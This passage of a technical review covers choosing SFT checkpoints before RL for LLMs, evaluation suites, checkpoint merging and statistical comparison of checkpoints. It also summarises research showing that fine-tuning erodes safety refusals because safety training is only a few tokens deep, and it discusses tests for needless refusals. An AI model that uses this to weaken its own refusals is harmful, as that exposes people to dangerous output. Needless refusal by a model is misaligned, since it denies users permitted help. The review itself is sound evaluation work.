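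Unstable updates, rather than lack of variety, may have made epoch 16 fail. RL systems usually generate responses with one program and compute the updates with another. The two should assign the same probability to each token, but they differ slightly, and the difference was about five times as large at epoch 16 as at epoch 8. The team suggests that the overfitted model was more likely to write tokens with extremely low probabilities, which make the updates unstable.

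That explanation makes the result less general. The experiment compared only three checkpoints, and the same team found that RL also collapsed when they made four updates from each batch of attempts instead of one. A more stable RL setup might have worked with the epoch 16 checkpoint.

Other studies also favoured an earlier start. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes agents that learn to navigate an app's screens. The researchers started RL from checkpoints taken after one to five epochs of SFT. The one-epoch model started RL with lower rewards but learned faster and finished with the highest. A short RL trial could therefore have led them to choose the wrong checkpoint. Kang and colleagues likewise warn that the model that improves fastest early on may not perform best in the end.

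In *SignalReasoner*, Sun (2026) saw a similar effect within a single epoch. He fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,542 examples, mostly worked solutions in signal processing and general mathematics. Validation loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684 and then crept up to about 0.71. Starting RL from the final checkpoint gave "noticeably worse" accuracy than starting from an earlier one, so he used the earlier one for all his main experiments. He gives no figures for the comparison, so readers can't judge the size of the effect.

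His other results show that the value of SFT can depend on the RL algorithm. With GRPO, the model scored 34.4% after SFT and RL and 34.5% after RL alone. With GMPO, a variant that limits the influence of unusual tokens, it scored 39.1% after SFT and RL and 34.6% after RL alone.

### Where a close fit did no harm

In one experiment, RL worked best after SFT had fitted the model much more closely to its training data. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, invented biographies of thousands of people and asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model questions about them. The model had to memorise some facts from the SFT data, while others appeared only in the prompt. SFT taught it to answer questions about each kind of fact separately, and RL then rewarded it for correctly answering questions that needed both, such as what job a newly appointed editor's business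 partner has.

The team started RL from four checkpoints:

| SFT steps | Training loss | Result after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | Poor |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | Much better |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | Best |
| 4,000 | 0.0004 | About the same as at 3,000 |

By the last checkpoint, the model had nearly memorised the training data. Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, had fallen by about 45% since step 3,000. Neither change worsened the result after reinforcement learning.

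The difference probably comes from what the model had memorised. This task required it to know the facts in the biographies, so a very low training loss was partly a sign of success. Memorising the solution to one mathematics problem is much less useful for solving the next. In addition, Kang and colleagues used loss on held-out examples, which can't be inferred from a low training loss.

It also matters whether SFT has already taught the task that RL will reward. When the team used SFT directly on the combined questions, the model gained much less from RL. On questions about relationships that no training question had used, its score rose from 26.1% to 33.1%, compared with a rise from 22.4% to 50.5% for the model that had learned the two skills separately. Close fitting may do less damage when the model still has to discover a new way of combining its skills.

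This experiment also shows a limit of pass@k. Given 512 attempts per question, the model with separate skills solved more questions after RL than before it. RL had apparently done more than make existing successes more frequent, so pass@k before RL would have understated what the model could learn.

Verma's practical advice also seems to conflict with stopping early, but it may not. He ends SFT when the loss flattens and the model's accuracy at predicting the next token in the examples stops rising. In one of his runs, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps while that accuracy rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. The loss can flatten long before repeated training does any damage, so his rule may well stop at a checkpoint that Kang and colleagues would also accept. He doesn't compare RL from different points in the same SFT run, so his account gives no evidence of whether a later checkpoint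 would have been better or worse.

Verma, too, has the model write its own answers rather than relying on loss alone. Before committing to a long RL run, he checks that some groups contain both successes and failures, and he decides in advance when to give up if they don't. This directly tests whether RL has anything to learn from, and it takes far less compute than 64 attempts at every problem.

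### Does this apply to instruction following?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, puzzles, factual questions and tool use. Instruction following differs in that many constraints are easy to meet occasionally, even for a model that usually breaks them.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, found that pass@64 on IFEval was more than 20% above pass@1 for two models that had been through SFT. They then trained both models with GRPO, using programs to check constraints such as length and a reasoning model to judge those such as style. Prompt-level accuracy rose from 68.4% to 84.5% for the SFT version of Tülu 3, and from 59.9% to 75.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. These gains are consistent with RL turning occasional successes into reliable ones. But there were only two models and they gained almost the same amount, so we can't tell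 from them whether a higher pass@64 leads to a larger gain.

Zhang and colleagues also tested PEAR on instruction-following tasks and report that it remained effective. This suggests that how a developer runs SFT can affect instruction following after RL, but a comparison of training methods doesn't show which checkpoint of an ordinary run to choose.

RL doesn't automatically repair instruction following that SFT has damaged. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares ordinary SFT on mathematics with PSFT, a version that limits how far each update can move the model. Both models then went through RL that rewarded only mathematics.

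| Model and method | Mathematics after SFT | Mathematics after RL | IFEval after SFT | IFEval after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary SFT | 48.0 | 52.4 | 54.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PSFT | 47.0 | 53.3 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary SFT | 36.8 | 40.5 | 33.5 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PSFT | 35.9 | 41.8 | 69.8 | 71.0 |

For both models, PSFT gave a lower mathematics score than ordinary SFT before RL and a higher one after it, but the differences are only about a point and could be due to chance. The IFEval differences are far too large to be chance. The original models had scored 73.9 and 78.1 on IFEval, and RL recovered none of the points they lost in ordinary SFT. If a developer plans RL on mathematics alone, a low IFEval score after SFT will therefore probably persist. A low score matters less if the RL will reward following constraints, as in Peng and colleagues'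 experiment.

None of these studies took several checkpoints from one SFT run, ranked them by instruction-following score, and then trained each with RL on constraints. Pass@k is a reasonable substitute until someone does, but it needs more care here than in mathematics. A model that meets a constraint once in 64 attempts may have done so with a nearly empty response that the verifier accepted. Before starting RL, a developer should read some of the rare successes to see whether they also answer the request.

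## Which other checks are run before a checkpoint is accepted?

Before accepting a checkpoint, developers test many abilities besides instruction following. Lambert says large labs work to improve their scores on about 50 priority evaluations and publish only some of the results. Developers of open models describe the process in more detail, including how they choose training data, settings and checkpoints.

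### Development and unseen benchmarks

*Tülu 3*, published in 2024, split its benchmarks into a development suite and an unseen suite. Lambert and colleagues used the development suite to compare datasets and training settings, and looked at the unseen suite only after choosing them. The development suite included IFEval, and the unseen suite included IFEval-OOD, a counterpart with different constraints.

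A team that uses IFEval scores to make dozens of decisions will tend to pick options that happen to suit IFEval, even if its training data contain no IFEval prompts. Scores on the unseen suite show how much of the improvement carries over.

Test questions can also get into training data by accident. Lambert reports that the *Tülu 3* team found overlaps between popular open datasets and well-known benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues used that team's filter for Olmo 3. The filter breaks each test question into overlapping runs of eight tokens and removes any training example that contains at least half of them. A reworded copy of the question could still get through.

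*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, used Tülu 3's unseen suite, without its programming tasks, as a final check. Olmo 3's developers treated IFEval as a development benchmark and IFBench as an unseen one. After SFT, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored higher on IFEval than the Think model, which reasons before answering (87.7% to 83.9%), but lower on IFBench (29.7% to 37.0%).

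### Choosing the data and the learning rate

To choose SFT data for the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples. They then added one kind of data at a time, up to 100,000 examples, and trained a separate model on each combination. The results include scores on HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Training data | IFEval | MMLU | AlpacaEval | HumanEval+ |
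|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 35.7 | 52.4 | 19.0 | 35.4 |
| Base mix and constraint examples | 70.4 | 64.1 | 34.2 | 25.0 |
| Base mix and safety examples | 40.9 | 53.8 | 33.0 | 31.7 |
| Base mix and SYNTHETIC-2 (verified reasoning examples) | 53.4 | 66.5 | 26.9 | 39.6 |

Training on constraint examples nearly doubled the model's IFEval score, but the model solved 17 fewer programming problems. Its MMLU score rose by almost 12 points. Practice with word limits is very unlikely to have taught it medicine or history, so it probably got better at giving its answer in the form the test expects.

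In the same experiment for the Instruct models, adding constraint examples also raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1 and lowered HumanEval+ from 23.2 to 14.6. Adding safety examples lowered HumanEval+ just as much, so the loss may have less to do with constraints than with programming becoming a smaller share of the data.

The team found that every dataset helped on at least one benchmark, so the final mix contains some of each. They had to use judgement to decide how much a gain on one benchmark should count against a loss on another.

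Teams usually choose the learning rate by trying several. For OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model, the developers tried five, from 1 to 5 millionths, and got the best result at 4 millionths. They then ran that setting again with another random seed. Repeating only the best setting can reveal that its first score was lucky, but a neighbouring setting that scored lower through bad luck would go unnoticed.

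### Merging checkpoints

Ettinger and colleagues didn't have to settle on a single run. Their final Think SFT checkpoint is a merge of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates. Merging averages the models' parameters one by one:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two checkpoints, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the first. If a parameter is 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other, equal weights give 0.3.

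Merging probably helps by cancelling some of the random movement in each model's parameters. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that during pretraining, merging recent checkpoints raised scores by 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was constant, but by less once it began to fall. SFT runs usually end with a low learning rate, so merging checkpoints from the end of one run may help little.

Some teams have tried merging and decided against it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a team that tested 22 merged versions of its base model and kept a single checkpoint. A merged model also needs its own tests, because the scores of the two original models don't guarantee how their average will behave.

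### Reading the responses

After narrowing the Think SFT candidates by benchmark score, Ettinger and colleagues asked each remaining candidate a series of "vibe-test" questions. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users compare models, defines a vibe test as trying a model on a specific task and judging it by subjective criteria.

Before the Instruct models' reinforcement learning stage, the Olmo 3 team kept two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test. It later chose among the RL checkpoints by average score, response length and another vibe test, which was meant to catch problems the benchmark suite didn't cover.

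Reading responses revealed a problem that the benchmark scores didn't show. The team trained the Instruct models with maximum response lengths of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, which made little difference to the scores. The team released the 7-billion-parameter model with the 8,000-token limit and the 32-billion-parameter model with the 16,000-token limit, because each had behaved badly with the other limit in an internal demo.

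Outsiders can't easily reproduce this kind of judgement, and a handful of questions can mislead. Lambert says labs also use blind human comparisons to assess qualities that benchmarks don't measure.

### Fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a different order of training. For the largest model, the team used reinforcement learning to train five experts. One specialised in instruction following and abstention, which usually means declining to answer when the model lacks the information. The team merged the experts, tested the result, and then used a final round of SFT to target the gaps that testing exposed, such as unfamiliar formats for agent tasks.

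In this recipe, the final SFT round comes after most of the reinforcement learning, so less training remains to repair any damage that round causes. The team evaluated its models throughout development to catch regressions.

Testing also exposed a fault that word-count checks don't cover. After long training on agent tasks, the smaller models tended to get stuck repeating themselves. The team collected examples of this from the models' own responses and used them for a short round of preference training. For the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models, the published scores on two benchmarks come from the checkpoints repaired this way. When a developer replaces a checkpoint late, readers need to know which version produced each score.

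### No common stopping rule

These reports cover how to choose a checkpoint in much more detail than when to stop training. Ettinger and colleagues trained their Think models for two epochs "to avoid overfitting" but give no score or loss at which a run should end. The overview in *K2-Horizon* gives the length of SFT for the largest model (8.6 days and 330 billion tokens) but doesn't specify what result would have ended it sooner.

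A plateau in training loss may not be a usable signal either. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) explains that its loss curves change partly because the training material changes in stages. A sudden drop can mean the next batch of examples is easier.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil-first model whose checkpoints had to pass a gate before release. Four checkpoints from one run, saved at steps 96, 192, 288 and 384, all failed and were never released. The released model came from step 700 of a separate run that started again from the base model. Unlike choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint, a gate like this can reject every checkpoint in a run.

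### Knowledge, reasoning and long documents

Olmo 3's post-training suite covers mathematics, reasoning, programming, knowledge, chat and safety as well as instruction following. Testing an ability with more than one benchmark can reveal a decline that a single benchmark would miss. During the final reinforcement learning stage, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's IFEval score rose from 82.0% to 85.6%, and its score on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, stayed at 69.1%. However, its score fell from 20.7% to 14.1% on PopQA, which also tests knowledge but uses short factual questions without answer options. Repeated PopQA runs vary by only about 0.16 points, so the fall isn't noise, though it may partly reflect a change in how the model answers.

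Long documents need a separate test because IFEval's prompts are short. A model that keeps a letter under 100 words might still overlook a repair clause on page 40 of a lease. Ettinger and colleagues used RULER, a set of artificial search and counting tasks, to develop their base model's long-context training, and held back another benchmark, HELMET, during that work. The 32-billion-parameter base model's RULER score fell from 96.1 with about 4,000 tokens of text to 79.7 with 65,000.

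Neither test is in the team's list of post-training benchmarks, so the published scores after SFT wouldn't show whether SFT had weakened the model's use of long documents.

### Refusing too little and too much

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on making a weapon. Later training can weaken this behaviour even when the new examples are harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets made models comply with more harmful requests, although deliberately harmful examples had a larger effect.

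A follow-up, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), suggests this happens because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal begins. If later training makes the model more likely to open with a direct answer, little stops it from continuing the answer. Limiting how far fine-tuning could change those first tokens made refusals more durable.

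Ettinger and colleagues' results include a more recent example, although they don't discuss it as one. They tested both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OpenThinker3-7B, a version of the Qwen model fine-tuned on mathematics, programming and science.

| Model | MATH | MMLU | IFEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.0 | 77.2 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 94.5 | 77.4 | 51.7 | 31.6 |

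A developer tracking only mathematics and MMLU scores would have missed both losses. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but differences in testing alone seem unlikely to have lowered the safety score by more than 40 points.

Safety scores can fall even when the training data include safety examples. The safety score of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Instruct model fell from 92.1 after SFT to 88.9 after DPO, although the preference data contained thousands of safety prompts. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 over the same step. The team doesn't report how much the safety score varies between runs, so part of the fall could be noise.

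A model that refuses everything would score 100% on a test of harmful requests, so a safety check also needs a test that counts needless refusals. This second test uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill the mould in a bathroom. A single safety score, like the one in Olmo 3's results tables, doesn't show which of the two results has changed.

According to *ACLArena* (2026), Microsoft AI gave MAI-Thinking-1 a light round of reinforcement learning to improve safety and style and reduce needless refusals. The company included some science and programming data in that round to protect the model's reasoning. *Agaram 2.5B* reports removing 1,767 safety examples that opened with an apology, so that only 15% of the safety responses began that way. This may help keep a model from apologising automatically.

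### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. To measure this, an evaluator sorts answers into groups by confidence and calculates the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $a_b$ is the share of the group that is correct, and $c_b$ is the model's average confidence in the group. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 50 answers and gets 35 right, and is 60% confident in another 50 and gets 30 right. The model is overconfident by 20 points in the first group, and its confidence matches its accuracy in the second, so the error is 0.10.

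Post-training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base model's confidence on MMLU questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was worse after post-training. Accuracy scores don't measure calibration, but a validation loss that rises while accuracy improves, as in some of the SFT runs described earlier, can be a sign of growing overconfidence.

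Published reports often omit calibration checks. Olmo 3's post-training benchmarks measure whether answers are right and which responses a judge prefers, but none tests calibration.

### An invented choice between three checkpoints

Suppose a developer has saved checkpoints A, B and C from one SFT run. All the scores in this example are invented.

| Check | Number of questions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
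| IFEval, prompt-level | 541 | 93.0% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 14,000 | 68.4% | 68.1% | 66.0% |
| Harmful requests refused | 400 | 97% | 96% | 90% |

C has the best IFEval score. If two checkpoints have scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions, and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

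The table applies this to C and B, in percentage points.

| Check | C minus B | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +0.4 | 1.3 | −2.1 to +2.9 |
| Knowledge | −2.1 | 0.56 | −3.2 to −1.0 |
| Refusals | −6.0 | 1.8 | −9.5 to −2.5 |

The developer should reject C because its two-prompt lead on IFEval is well within the noise, while its losses on the other checks are too large to be noise. C gets 294 more knowledge questions wrong than B and complies with 40 harmful requests, compared with 16 for B.

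The choice between A and B is closer. B leads by 2.0 points on IFEval, with a standard error of 1.4, so by that formula the lead could be due to chance. The paired comparison described earlier is more sensitive because it counts only the prompts on which the two differ. Suppose B passes 17 prompts that A fails, and A passes 6 that B fails. If the checkpoints were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time, so B's lead is probably real.

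Pairing also makes C's loss of knowledge clearer. If B alone is right on 847 questions and C alone is right on 553, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.56 points to 0.27. But pairing cannot make C's two-prompt lead on IFEval significant, because C would need a lead of six even if it were right on every prompt where the two differ.

A is slightly ahead of B on knowledge and refusals, but both differences are within the noise. That doesn't show that B is as good as A. Chang, Zhang and Wu likewise treat an interval that includes zero in their own results as inconclusive, not as evidence of equality. B's true refusal rate could be as much as 3.5 points below A's. If the developer had decided beforehand to accept a loss of no more than two points, 400 requests would be too few to tell whether B met that limit. With the same scores and independent errors, the test would need about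 2,600.

B is a reasonable choice if the developer values the IFEval gain and further refusal tests go well. A is the more cautious choice. Statistics can't determine how many obeyed word limits are worth one more answer to a harmful request.

### Why many checks raise false alarms

Each additional check gives chance another opportunity to produce an apparent loss. The developers of *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* compared their final SFT checkpoint with a later one on 35 benchmarks. Suppose two checkpoints were equally good on all 35, and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

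$$1 - 0.95^{35} \approx 0.83$$

Real benchmarks overlap, so the exact figure would differ, but a developer who rejected every checkpoint with a significant loss on any benchmark would reject many good ones.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of checks. With 35 checks, a difference must exceed about 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.96. C's losses in the invented example, at 3.7 and 3.3 standard errors, would still exceed that.

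A stricter threshold also makes real losses harder to detect. If C had refused 93% of the harmful requests instead of 90%, it would have complied with 28 of them, compared with B's 16. That difference is 1.9 standard errors, too small to count even under the ordinary 5% rule. Averaging all the scores avoids the problem of many comparisons but makes losses even harder to detect, since a six-point fall on one of 20 benchmarks lowers the average by 0.3 points.

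A better response to an alarm is to test the same ability again with new questions. If the two checkpoints are equal, the second test has only about a 1 in 40 chance of showing another significant loss for the same checkpoint. For refusals, where a missed loss could do harm, it makes sense to run a large test from the start.
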